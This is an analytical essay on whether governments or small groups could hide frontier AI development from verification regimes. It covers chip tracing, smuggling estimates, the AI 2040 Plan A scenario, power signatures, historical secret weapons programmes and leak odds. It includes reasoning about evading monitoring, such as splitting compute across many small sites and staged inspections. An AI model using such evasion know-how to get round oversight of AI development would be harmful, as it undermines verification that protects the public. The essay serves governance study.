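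Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison includes two earlier proposals for finding hidden sites. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists more methods, including satellites, power monitoring, ground sensors, signals intelligence and records of where AI researchers work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, includes satellites, aircraft and signals intelligence, but not power monitoring, ground sensors or employment records. Its list would therefore be weaker against a site that looks ordinary but uses a lot of power. Both proposals also rely on whistleblowers and other human sources. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, neither examines how well its methods would work as sites get smaller.

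### Counting chips

A government can add up the chips that factories have made and try to trace where they went, instead of searching for buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch has traced 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to the companies that own them. It attributes 1.12 million of the rest to China, without naming the companies, and 3.36 million to small companies and unknown owners.

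Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of those as well, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Any real hidden cluster is likely to be much smaller, because the missing chips probably belong to many owners and a million H100s in one place would draw about 1,000 MW.

The bound has a more serious weakness in the other direction, because it assumes that a secret project would use untraced chips. A government could instead requisition chips from a company publicly known to own them. A chip's location may also be unknown even when its owner is known. Epoch has identified the sites that hold only about 15% of the world's frontier chips, or some 3 million, though it searched only for large sites.

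Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, owns chips whose location is uncertain. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, while Nvidia's check of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. The reporting suggests the rest may have gone to China, but nobody has proved it.

### Smuggled chips

Smuggling is the best-documented way for chips to disappear from official records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total computing power and about 3% of the world's.

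Epoch combined two estimates. For the first, it added up the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then discounted doubtful allegations and allowed for undiscovered cases, which gave a median of about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the volume each might sell and added an allowance for buyers who import directly, which gave about 700,000.

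The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch assumes that investigators detect about 25% of diverted computing power, with a range of 10% to 80%. It chose 25% partly by comparison with tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be poor guides to a trade that a foreign government has reason to tolerate. The two estimates overlap, which is mildly reassuring. The dealer figures partly follow an earlier model from the Center for a New American Security, so their agreement with that model's results is not independent support.

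Known cases range from single dealers to industrial operations. American prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted servers worth $2.5 billion to a front company, which Epoch converts to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. CNAS (2025) describes a $120 million order for 2,400 H100s. According to an account quoted by Epoch, an order of that value for a Chinese appliance company was big enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia's staff to ensure proper installation. Several resellers and start-ups in China told journalists that getting restricted chips was easy.

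The trade shows that hundreds of thousands of chips can enter a country without appearing in its official imports, but not that any of them are in a secret government project. The dealers sell to many customers, and selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so the chips are probably scattered among private firms and universities. A government planning a covert programme would have to collect them or procure its own, and either would create new records and witnesses.

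Buyers can also exploit gaps in enforcement without smuggling. According to C4ADS, exporters must already trace their customers' customers, but checks on intermediaries are inconsistent. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) describes a loophole for sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Nobody knows how many chips were sold through it, though orders from Southeast Asia had surged over the previous year. Epoch's total also excludes computing power that Chinese customers rent from data centres abroad, which US rules generally allow.

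Governments may know more than these public estimates suggest. In the Supermicro case, US officials put a hold on shipments to the front company long before prosecutors announced the charges, so an outsider relying on published cases would have learned of it much later.

### A covert Chinese programme under a deal

The most detailed public estimate of how much computing power a state could hide comes from Plan A, the centre of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026). The team presents this scenario as a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree to limit AI development, declare their chips and move them to sites that the other side can inspect.

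In its supplement on covert projects, the team assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal takes effect. If China does this competently and the United States carries out the plan's policies equally competently, the team estimates that China could keep between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating. The median at publication was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for later detection.

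The team estimates that the two governments' joint search for existing chips would miss 1.5% of them overall, according to Astral Codex Ten. A cheating state could keep roughly what the search missed. The governments would also control the chip factories and let them sell only to licensed customers. These controls matter most, because they would stop a covert project from buying more chips after the deal begins.

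In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. About half of the world's stock goes to AI research, so the covert project has roughly 0.5% as much computing power as open projects use for research. The full 80% interval, applied to the same world total, runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

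The team argues that a project so far behind in computing power would progress slowly. Astral Codex Ten reports the team's estimate that an AI trained on the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive strategic advantage. Daniel Kokotajlo similarly told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

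Better algorithms are the main threat to that conclusion, because a secret project could learn them from published research without having to obtain more chips. Plan A therefore proposes slowing algorithmic progress and having the open projects advance mainly by adding hardware. If someone found a method that needed far less computing power, 500,000 H100-equivalents might be more than a secret project needed.

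The estimates for later detection are much vaguer than those for diversion. A member of the team thought it "very likely" that the monitors would find a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents, but was less sure of this than of the rest. In the scenario, confidence that no covert project survives comes only by 2040, after the invention of reliable lie detectors and of ways to inspect AI work without exposing trade secrets. The team also considered a Chinese programme under a hydroelectric dam, where power and cooling water would be nearby, and judged it would probably fail.

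But "unambiguous evidence" is a demanding standard. American analysts might find unexplained purchases, or hear from an informant, and strongly suspect a hidden project without being able to prove it. The estimate leaves open whether a president would end the agreement over such a suspicion.

All these figures assume that the monitoring exists and works, but much of it doesn't yet. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman points out that Plan A needs declarations covering about 99% of the world's AI computing power, and that the project admits in its own assessment that many essential systems have not been built. The two states would also have to trust each other's opening declarations to some extent, because inspectors who start with a false inventory may check the declared chips carefully and still miss the hidden ones. Friedman's objection is strongest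 for the first years of a deal, when a covert stock would be largest relative to everyone else's.

### The power supply for a hidden half-million

A simple calculation shows what 500,000 H100-equivalents would mean physically. At about 130 MW for every 100,000 H100s, they would draw:

5 × 130 MW = 650 MW

Koopmanschap and Barten's rounder figure of 1 kW per chip gives 500 MW. Either way, a project using H100s would be among the world's largest AI data centres. Meta's Prometheus site uses 691 MW, according to beSpacific's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, a repost of the 404 Media article. Epoch's September 2026 ranking of operating sites puts the largest, xAI's Colossus 2, at about 946 MW.

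Newer chips do more work for each unit of electricity. Epoch's estimates for Google's Omaha site allow a rough comparison:

| Chips | Computing power (H100-equivalents) | Power for the computers | Power for 500,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omaha, September 2026 | 199,000 | 237 MW | about 595 MW |
| Omaha, projected for late 2028 | 904,000 | 395 MW | about 220 MW |

These figures leave out cooling, so a whole site would need more. The projection may be wrong, but if it is about right, the same computing power will need only a third as much electricity in 2028 as it would with H100s. A load of 220 MW is still very large, but well within the range of ordinary cryptocurrency mines and smelters.

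More efficient chips also increase the computing power a state could hide. The signs visible to satellites depend on heat, so Koopmanschap and Barten's detection threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents is in effect a threshold of about 10 MW. With the chips that Epoch projects for Omaha, a 10 MW site could hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents. A government that still assumed 10,000 H100-equivalents per 10 MW would underestimate the computing power of a small site.

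A state might divide the project among smaller sites, if its engineers could train one model across them. At 10 MW each, 220 MW would need 22 sites. Suppose that each has a 95% chance of escaping notice for a year, and that the chances are independent. The chance that nobody finds any of them is:

0.95²² ≈ 32%

These numbers are only an illustration. Dividing the project makes each building less conspicuous but gives observers more chances to find one. Finding one site might not expose the others, especially if it looked like an ordinary data centre.

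### Hiding without a deal

Kokotajlo's team puts the probability of Plan A, or something like it, at 5–20%. Without such an agreement, hiding computing power is much easier. No state has to declare its chips, so an undisclosed data centre breaks no agreement. Rivals can use satellites, trade data and spies, but they have no right to inspect a building or see its electricity bills.

A government also isn't limited to missing chips. Epoch's figures imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or around 9% of a world total near 22 million. The government could in principle assign any of these to a secret project, even those in data centres that foreign analysts had already mapped. The upper end of Plan A's estimate is 1.4%. The two percentages refer to different years and are only roughly comparable, but the gap is large. A deal would restrict a covert project to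 leftover chips, while today it could use the country's main supply.

Half a million H100-equivalents would also have mattered more in 2025 than in the Plan A scenario. In 2025 they would have made up a little over 2% of the world's stock, and equalled about three-quarters of xAI's. By 2029 they would make up 0.25% of the world's stock. A project that hides its chips and cannot buy more falls behind quickly as the rest of the world builds. If other states stopped building data centres, or dismantled the ones they had, a hidden stock would remain important and might become dangerous.

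Arnold's objection that observers can learn little from hardware about what a project is doing would also apply in full. Strider, a company that sells intelligence on foreign competitors, counts more than 250 AI data centres in China's national network. A rival could probably find most of the large ones, but would then have to work out which, if any, were training frontier models for the state.

The Financial Times reported in January 2025 that the Chinese military was building an enormous complex outside the capital, "Beijing Military City", which American intelligence believed would be a wartime command centre. Joe Webster, in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, suggests that it could also house a data centre for developing human-level AI. He offers no direct evidence, and his own preliminary review, which he describes as non-specialist, found no public sign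 of large-scale AI computing there.

Webster adds that a government committed to a secret programme would try to conceal any evidence. That is true, but it applies equally to every other large building site in China, so it doesn't show that this site is part of one. The claim remains unconfirmed, but evidence of power and cooling could help test it. A site with 500,000 H100-equivalents would need hundreds of megawatts of power and a matching cooling plant, which are hard to explain as part of a command bunker.

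## What past secret programmes show about leaks and detection

A state that hides a data centre must also keep the people who build and run it quiet. Satellites can show a rival where a project is, but Hendrycks and Khoja count on spies and insiders to reveal what it can do. Earlier secret programmes give some idea of how often spies and insiders reveal such secrets and how long it takes.

### The Manhattan Project

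The wartime American project to build an atomic bomb employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* The FBI checked their backgrounds, and the scientists at Los Alamos could discuss their work only with their closest colleagues. Most employees never knew what they were making. Harry Truman knew almost nothing about the project until he became president in April 1945. The American public learned of the bomb on 6 August that year, three years after the army set the project up.

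The Soviet Union learned of the Allied work on an atomic bomb early. Its agents in London obtained British research on a uranium bomb in the autumn of 1941, before the American army had taken charge of the American project. Later Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, physicists at Los Alamos, passed on details of the plutonium bomb. When Truman told Stalin in July 1945 that he had a new weapon of unusual force, Stalin showed no surprise. Germany, which had no such agents, learned so little that its captured nuclear physicists at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima.

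In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov inferred, without help from spies, that Western physicists were working on an atomic bomb. He had co-discovered spontaneous fission in 1940, and while serving in the air force he searched foreign journals for reactions to his paper. He found none, and noticed that the leading Western physicists had stopped publishing on fission altogether. American and British physicists had indeed been withholding their papers, and this secrecy gave Flerov his clue. In April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. The Soviet government already had reports from its agents, so the letter's influence is hard to measure.

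### The Soviet bomb

American officials assumed the Soviet Union would try to build an atomic bomb, but they misjudged when it would succeed. As War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* recounts, the intelligence agencies thought 1953 was the most likely date. Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, predicted twenty years, and Truman thought "never". The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, and an American weather aircraft collected radioactive dust from the explosion five days later. On 20 September, a CIA memorandum still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date.

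According to Jackson in *Book Review Roundtable*, the historian Vince Houghton argues that American intelligence did well against Germany's nuclear programme because Groves ran the whole effort, and did worse against the Soviet Union's because that work lacked central control. Geography probably mattered too. American teams followed the Allied armies into Germany and captured its scientists, which nobody could do in the Soviet Union.

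The agencies knew that the project existed but misjudged its progress by four years. The same error about an AI project could span an entire moderate takeoff.

### Biopreparat

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling such weapons. Soon afterwards it created Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for drugs and vaccines, whose institutes worked on plague, anthrax and other diseases for military use. Tens of thousands of people took part in the wider weapons programme.

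Western governments had reason to be suspicious after anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people. Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat, and some prominent Western scientists found the explanation plausible. Analysts could not tell from pictures of Biopreparat's buildings whether they were used to make weapons, because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant use much of the same equipment.

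Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, provided the proof when he defected to Britain in 1989 during a trip to France. He described a programme far larger than British and American analysts had imagined. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy director, left for the United States in 1992 and supplied much of the remaining detail. The British and American governments first raised the matter privately with Mikhail Gorbachev, so the public learned of the programme later than they did.

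### Iraq and Iran

Iraq pursued a nuclear bomb despite belonging to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects the nuclear sites that member states declare. It became more secretive after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes that part of the secret work went on in buildings next to the declared ones. National intelligence agencies didn't find the hidden sites, though the negotiators who designed the inspections had tended to assume they would. In a declassified study in a Wilson Center collection, the CIA had found "no hard evidence" that Iraq was intent on a weapons capability, but thought one would suit the country's regional ambitions. Only Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War gave inspectors the access that exposed the programme.

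In 2003 American intelligence made the opposite mistake and reported weapons programmes that Iraq no longer had. Its analysts had missed a lot in 1991, so they had some reason to doubt that a lack of evidence meant Iraq had no programmes.

Iran's centrifuge programme, which began in the mid-1980s, "remained largely secret until 2002", according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. That year an Iranian dissident group publicly revealed two secret sites, but Baker finds the case compelling that American intelligence had tipped off the IAEA before the group's announcement. Iran later declared another hidden plant shortly before Western governments announced it, reportedly because it had learned that their intelligence agencies knew about the plant.

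Iran also had less to hide than the Manhattan Project. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear proliferation specialist quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), says the wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge employed some 12,000 people, covered forty-four acres and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, he says, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that made enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and could run on a single diesel generator.

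### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

In 1970 James Ellis, who worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that two people could in principle exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key. His colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found practical methods in 1973 and 1974. GCHQ told its American counterpart, the National Security Agency, but kept this major discovery from the public for 27 years, until 1997.

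It gave Britain very little. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea independently in 1976, and three researchers at MIT published a version of Cocks's method the following year. Outsiders had caught up without a leak, much as Christiano would expect, and the British work stayed secret long after Britain had lost its lead.

The table puts the cases side by side. The dates are approximate, because suspicion usually came well before proof.

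| Programme | People involved | Years hidden | Hidden from | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Nearly 129,000 at its peak | 3 (1942–45) | The American public and Germany, but not the Soviet Union | The United States announced it after Hiroshima |
| Soviet bomb | Hundreds of thousands, including prisoners | 4 (1945–49) | The United States, which knew of the effort but not its progress | An aircraft collected fallout from the first test |
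| Biopreparat | Tens of thousands in the wider programme | About 16 (1973–89) | The public and Western governments, which had suspicions but no proof | A senior scientist defected |
| Iraq's nuclear programme | Several thousand | About 10 (1981–91) | Inspectors and, for the most part, Western agencies | Iraq lost a war and had to admit inspectors |
| Iran's centrifuge programme | No reliable public figure | About 17 (1985–2002) | The public and inspectors; Western agencies for an unknown part of the time | Dissidents announced it, perhaps after an American tip to the IAEA |
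| GCHQ's cryptography | A handful | 27 (1970–97) | The public, but not the American agency | GCHQ published it |

The number of people involved does not predict how long a secret lasted. Biopreparat had thousands of times as many members as the GCHQ group and still kept the full truth from foreign governments for about sixteen years. It mattered more whether a well-informed insider talked to another government, and how soon. Several of these secrets lasted longer than any moderate takeoff would.

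### How often agencies get it right

A few famous cases cannot show how intelligence agencies usually perform. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman (2014) found that US agencies had never systematically evaluated the accuracy of their estimates, so scholars have had to do it from declassified files.

Alex Bollfrass reports the most favourable record for intelligence agencies. He compared American, British and German assessments of nuclear programmes during the Cold War and summarised the results for the political science site Good Authority. American and British estimates were right well over 90% of the time, while the continental European services were wrong half the time. When the agencies erred, they usually thought a country was less advanced than it was, and since the 1960s such underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates.

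He found that agencies judged larger and more complex programmes less accurately, even though they collected more information about them. Agencies also did worse on programmes that relied heavily on imports, which is surprising because a supply chain should leave records. Large purchases of chips could therefore reveal that an AI programme exists without helping analysts judge how far it has got.

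Alexander Montgomery reached a much gloomier conclusion. According to Koch in *Weapons grade*, Montgomery examined how American intelligence had judged 16 states suspected of seeking the bomb, from wartime Germany to Iraq in the 1990s, and found that it had overestimated nine of them. *Misunderestimation* (2006), an early conference paper on the same question, also covers 16 of the 25 states thought to have sought the bomb. It reports that overestimates were much more common than either underestimates or correct estimates, mainly because existing policy distorted the analysis. Montgomery and Adam Mount published an article under nearly the same title in 2014.

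The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Bollfrass scored individual assessments, whereas Montgomery judged whole countries, and only those suspected of wanting a bomb. An agency can assess a country correctly for years and still get the important change wrong.

An agency can also have a high accuracy rate and still be poor at finding secret programmes. Suppose it assesses 100 countries, eight of which have a hidden weapons programme. If it reports that none does, it is right 92% of the time but has missed every programme. Real agencies did far better than this, but the example shows why a government can't use an overall accuracy rate to judge how likely it is to discover a hidden AI project.

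Jeffrey Richelson's *Spying on the Bomb* (2006) covers American nuclear intelligence country by country, from wartime Germany to Iran and North Korea, and is more a narrative history than a count of cases. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* examines India and Argentina, and finds that agencies usually described present capabilities accurately but had far more trouble predicting what a government would do next. In 1969 British intelligence told ministers to expect at least six months' warning of an Indian nuclear test, unless it was a single demonstration. India carried out a test in 1974, and British intelligence had given no warning.

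In Argentina, British and American assessments described the government's intentions fairly well but missed a secret uranium enrichment plant. The CIA later claimed to have known about the plant since 1981, though its earlier assessments do not mention it. A former Argentine official recalled that an American attaché had asked to inspect the site after seeing satellite images, and that his hosts arranged "a false visit in which everything was camouflaged." If his account is true, the staged visit dispelled suspicions that the satellite images had correctly raised.

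#### The record of inspectors

Baker reviewed the inspection systems behind treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, American–Soviet limits on missiles and warheads, and bans on nuclear tests. In each area, the strongest system has had no known major failure. That is encouraging, but states have rarely put these systems to the test. The IAEA's stronger rules have been in force in some countries since the late 1990s, but no country is known to have tried to build or run a secret plant for making nuclear fuel or bomb material while subject to them.

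Under the earlier, weaker rules, seven states pursued nuclear weapons while belonging to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors repeatedly failed to detect their work. They missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, weapons research in Yugoslavia and illicit purchases by South Korea. In North Korea, they did find that the government had understated its plutonium. None of the seven obtained a bomb while a member, though North Korea did after leaving. The inspectors' failures therefore did less harm than they might have, partly because building a bomb took so long.

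Intelligence agencies found most of the secret sites. IAEA inspectors investigated such sites in four countries, and in three of them, Syria, North Korea and Iran, they acted mainly or entirely on agencies' tips. In the fourth, Iraq, they had special powers after the war. Routine procedures did not lead them to a secret site in any of the four. But inspectors also help the agencies. Bollfrass found that stricter inspections were associated with better intelligence, even when inspectors were only checking the accounts of open sites. An agency watching a foreign AI programme has no comparable inspectors to help it.

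### The secrets that never came out

All these studies can include only programmes that somebody eventually exposed or admitted. They therefore miss the best-kept secrets and underestimate how long secrets last, a bias that archival work cannot remove.

The constant-risk model from the discussion of timing shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose 100 programmes all started 30 years ago and the true mean time to discovery is 30 years. About 63 of them would have been discovered by now, after an average of roughly twelve and a half years. A historian who studied only those 63 would think secrets last less than half as long as they really do, because the 37 programmes that are still secret would be missing from the sample.

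Baker gives two reasons to think few nuclear programmes are missing from the record. Governments want nuclear weapons largely for deterrence and prestige, and both require other states to know about them. New leaders may also disclose what their predecessors hid. South Africa announced in 1993 that it had built six bombs and dismantled them. Foreign governments had suspected a weapons programme since 1977, when a Soviet satellite spotted a test site in the Kalahari desert, but did not know the size of the arsenal.

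Baker's first reason, that a hidden bomb deters nobody, is weaker for AI. A government could use a hidden AI for research, code-breaking or economic planning for years and gain nothing by announcing it. GCHQ had no need to reveal its discovery either. His second reason, that new leaders disclose old secrets, still applies, but a new government may take office long after the takeoff is over.

The public record also understates agencies' successes, because agencies often keep them quiet to protect their sources, while parliamentary inquiries and journalists publicise their failures. The detection of Iran's programme may be one success that outsiders credited to somebody else. The record therefore omits both the programmes that nobody found and some that agencies found but never mentioned, and nobody knows which group is larger.

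### Why governments choose secrecy for risky research

States hide weapons programmes mainly from enemies. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, describe how a state's approach depends on the risk of discovery. When detection is likely, a state may openly build up civilian technology and put off the decision to make weapons. A state that thinks it can escape notice is more likely to hide a weapons programme, while one that cares more about speed than secrecy may race in the open. The hidden programmes in the historical record were therefore disproportionately those whose leaders expected to avoid detection.

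Officials may also want to hide research from their own superiors. In *Secret Innovation*, Joseph and Poznansky (2024) try to explain why secretive agencies have produced inventions such as the reconnaissance satellite, when most scholars think that openness helps innovation. To protect secrets from foreign rivals, agencies let staff withhold information from colleagues, overseers and even their own managers. This internal secrecy lets staff begin some controversial research that no manager would approve.

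In one model, a researcher has an idea that could be very valuable but is politically dangerous. In an open organisation, even a pilot study needs a manager's approval, and a manager who approves it shares the blame if it goes wrong. In a secretive organisation, the researcher can run the pilot alone, at greater personal risk, and ask for approval only if it succeeds.

Invented numbers make the logic clearer. Suppose that the idea has a 10% chance of success and that success is worth 100 to both people, so the expected benefit to each is 10. If the manager approves the pilot, the political risk costs him 12, and he refuses. If the researcher runs it in secret, she bears a cost of 8 and the manager, who can plead ignorance, bears only 3:

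researcher's expected gain = 10 − 8 = 2

manager's expected gain = 10 − 3 = 7

In Joseph and Poznansky's model, the manager chooses not to monitor the researcher even when monitoring is free and perfect, because both are better off if he doesn't know about the work. If he looked, he would become responsible and have to stop it, and his gain would fall from 7 to zero. This can happen even when the two agree about everything, since secrecy only shifts the blame away from the manager.

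The main historical cases are CORONA, which produced the first American reconnaissance satellites, and MKULTRA, the CIA's attempt to master mind control. The same freedom produced a very useful technology and a notorious scandal. The model explains why risky projects start, but it doesn't show that the people running them will choose good ones.

Political leaders may not know about a secret AI project in their own country, so a foreign service that reads a minister's messages could find nothing, and the minister's denial could be sincere. Financial oversight may not help much with detection either. Joseph and Poznansky quote an official at the American government's audit office who wrote in 2001 that the office had not actively audited the CIA since the early 1960s.

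The argument is strongest for early experiments, which a few people could run on computers their agency already owns. It is weaker for a project that needs half a million H100-equivalents, because somebody senior has to approve the money, the site and the power supply.

### How AI differs from earlier secrets

#### Copying and counting

Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a design in 1945, but Soviet engineers still needed four years to produce the plutonium and build the bomb. A spy in an AI project could take the finished product by copying the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a computer needs to run the model. The weights take up perhaps several terabytes, and AI Frontiers observes that anyone with unrestricted access could copy them easily. The thief would still need chips to run the model, but would not have to train it.

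One disloyal insider could therefore destroy more of a secret AI project's lead than Fuchs did of the Manhattan Project's. A rival government that obtained the stolen model could also test it to learn what it can do, but would have little reason to tell anyone else. The Soviet Union, for example, knew about the Manhattan Project for years and never warned the American public.

AI would be harder for inspectors to account for than nuclear material. The IAEA can measure the material entering and leaving a plant and look for a shortfall. Its threshold for concern is 8 kg of plutonium, about enough for one weapon. Copying a file leaves the original intact, so no inventory would show a shortfall. Nuclear work also contaminates its surroundings. Inspectors who took environmental samples at three suspected Iranian sites found uranium particles that Iran had difficulty explaining. A server used to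 train a secret model leaves no such residue once its disks are erased.

An international network of sensors detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests, and fallout exposed the first Soviet test within days. An AI project would also not have to carry out anything like a nuclear test, so it could pass a dangerous threshold without producing such a signal.

#### Missing papers and missing people

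Flerov's inference worked because physicists normally published their results. Suppose 5% of leading physicists would stop publishing on fission in an ordinary year, but 90% would stop if their governments recruited them for secret work. Silence would then be 18 times as likely if there was a secret project. In AI, many researchers at the leading companies already publish little about their best methods. If 60% of them would be silent without a secret project and 90% with one, silence would be only one and a half times as likely under a secret project, which makes it very weak evidence.

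Researchers disappearing from public view are a better sign of a secret project than papers that stop appearing. If several hundred well-known researchers left their jobs within a few months without naming a new employer, colleagues, recruiters and journalists would ask where they had gone. Strict vetting might make the departures more noticeable, because the researchers who were turned away would know which of their colleagues had left. By one measure that AI Frontiers cites, nearly half of the top AI researchers come originally from China, so an American project vetted like the Manhattan Project might have to turn many of them away.

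A government can avoid most of this by having a laboratory do classified work in its existing offices, so that no researchers disappear. Disappearances are therefore a better sign of a new project in a new place than of classified work at a company already at the frontier.

#### Fewer people who could talk

The simplest argument that automation would help secrecy, by leaving fewer people in the know, is arithmetical. Suppose that each person who understands the project has a 0.1% chance per year of exposing it, independently of the others. With 1,000 such people, the chance that nobody does so in three years is:

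0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

With 100 people it is about 74%. It is also easier to choose loyal people for a small group. Biopreparat needed thousands of trained scientists, and any of them might have become disillusioned, as Pasechnik did. If AI systems had done the work, the Soviet government would have needed far fewer scientists, and fewer people could have objected or refused to do work they considered wrong. Allison and Herzog similarly worry that AI may soon replace the skilled staff a state needs to design a nuclear bomb and hide it.

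The best reply is that total numbers were never the main problem. Well over 100,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project without revealing it to the public, and most of them had little to reveal. The damaging leaks came from a few scientists who understood the bomb. In Biopreparat, too, the decisive witnesses were senior people. Automation removes junior staff first, and the leaders and senior scientists who remain may each know more than before, because there are fewer colleagues among whom to divide the secrets. Foreign agencies would also concentrate on them. If these changes raised each person's risk of exposing the project tenfold, to 1% a year, then 100 people would be as likely to leak as the original 1,000:

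0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

Automation could also create new ways to leak. Automated researchers would work through software, and managers would want records of that work. An intruder who reached those records might learn more in a night than Fuchs could pass on in a year. The project would also still need builders, suppliers and power engineers, at least until machines replaced them too.

The reply is convincing for a project that still has a hundred well-informed people, since a handful of insiders has been enough to expose much larger programmes. It becomes less convincing as the number falls. Five or ten people who chose one another and all expect to benefit are more like the GCHQ mathematicians than like Biopreparat, and the mathematicians' work stayed secret until GCHQ decided to disclose it.

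## Could a small group do it in a basement?

Ten people who trust one another might keep a secret for decades, as the GCHQ mathematicians did. But those mathematicians needed little more than pencil and paper. A basement AI project would be limited to the computing power that ten people could buy, rent or steal.

### The last missing idea

The case for worry starts with how much AI research is already public. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a small team that combines published insights and supplies the last one itself. His *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) gives the economic reason this could work. Software and algorithms are non-rival goods, so one group can use them without leaving less for anyone else.

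Such a team would not need a large building, power line or chip order. Many proposals for oversight would also miss it. For example, Baker and colleagues designed their verification scheme for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and deliberately excluded smaller ones.

Some important ideas have taken little computing power to develop. In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and trained their best version on eight chips in three and a half days. Although they worked at a large company, eight chips would fit in a basement.

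Bostrom also noted that copying an idea takes time and effort. Leading developers have published much less since he wrote, so a team working from public papers may now lack several of the ideas it needs.

### What frontier training costs

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimated that the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4, used about 1,000 times as much compute as the largest models trained by volunteers. This implies that models like Grok 4 took several times 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. The compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

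CNAS described a $120 million order for 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 per chip. This was a smuggler's price, so a lawful buyer would probably pay less. The table uses this price for the first three rows, and it uses Epoch's rough figure of $30 billion for a gigawatt site. It assumes that the chips run for 100 days at 30% of their maximum speed.

| Hardware | Approximate cost | Operations in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
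| 8 H100s | $400,000 | 4 × 10²² |
| 1,000 H100s | $50 million | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| 100,000 H100s | $5 billion | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| A gigawatt data centre | $30 billion | 3 × 10²⁷ |

Renting chips is much cheaper for a single attempt. Assuming a price of $2.50 per chip per hour, 1,000 chips would cost about $6 million for 100 days. A well-funded small group could afford that, but it would get about a quarter of the compute used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Developers also need compute for experiments and failed runs.

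### How quickly the requirement falls

A small group might wait for the computing power it needs to fall, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a well-known early image-recognition system, fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months.

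Estimates for language models vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that the compute needed to reach a fixed result fell about threefold a year. Its data ran from 2012 to 2023 and covered only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two similar figures, including a guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

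Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated about sixfold in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 38 tests to put 179 models on a single scale of capability. To measure how much extra compute alone raises a score, they compared models within Meta's LLaMA families that had the same training recipe but different amounts of compute. They attributed the rest of the improvement in frontier models to better algorithms and data. The estimate depends heavily on which family they use. It is fourfold with LLaMA 2 and twentyfold with LLaMA 3.1, and the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold.

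The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The analysis covers 2023 to 2025 and includes the later stages of training. It tracks the least compute anyone had used to reach each level of capability. That amount fell at a median rate of 16-fold a year, or about 60-fold using a weighted average. The paper's forecast for the next year is about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

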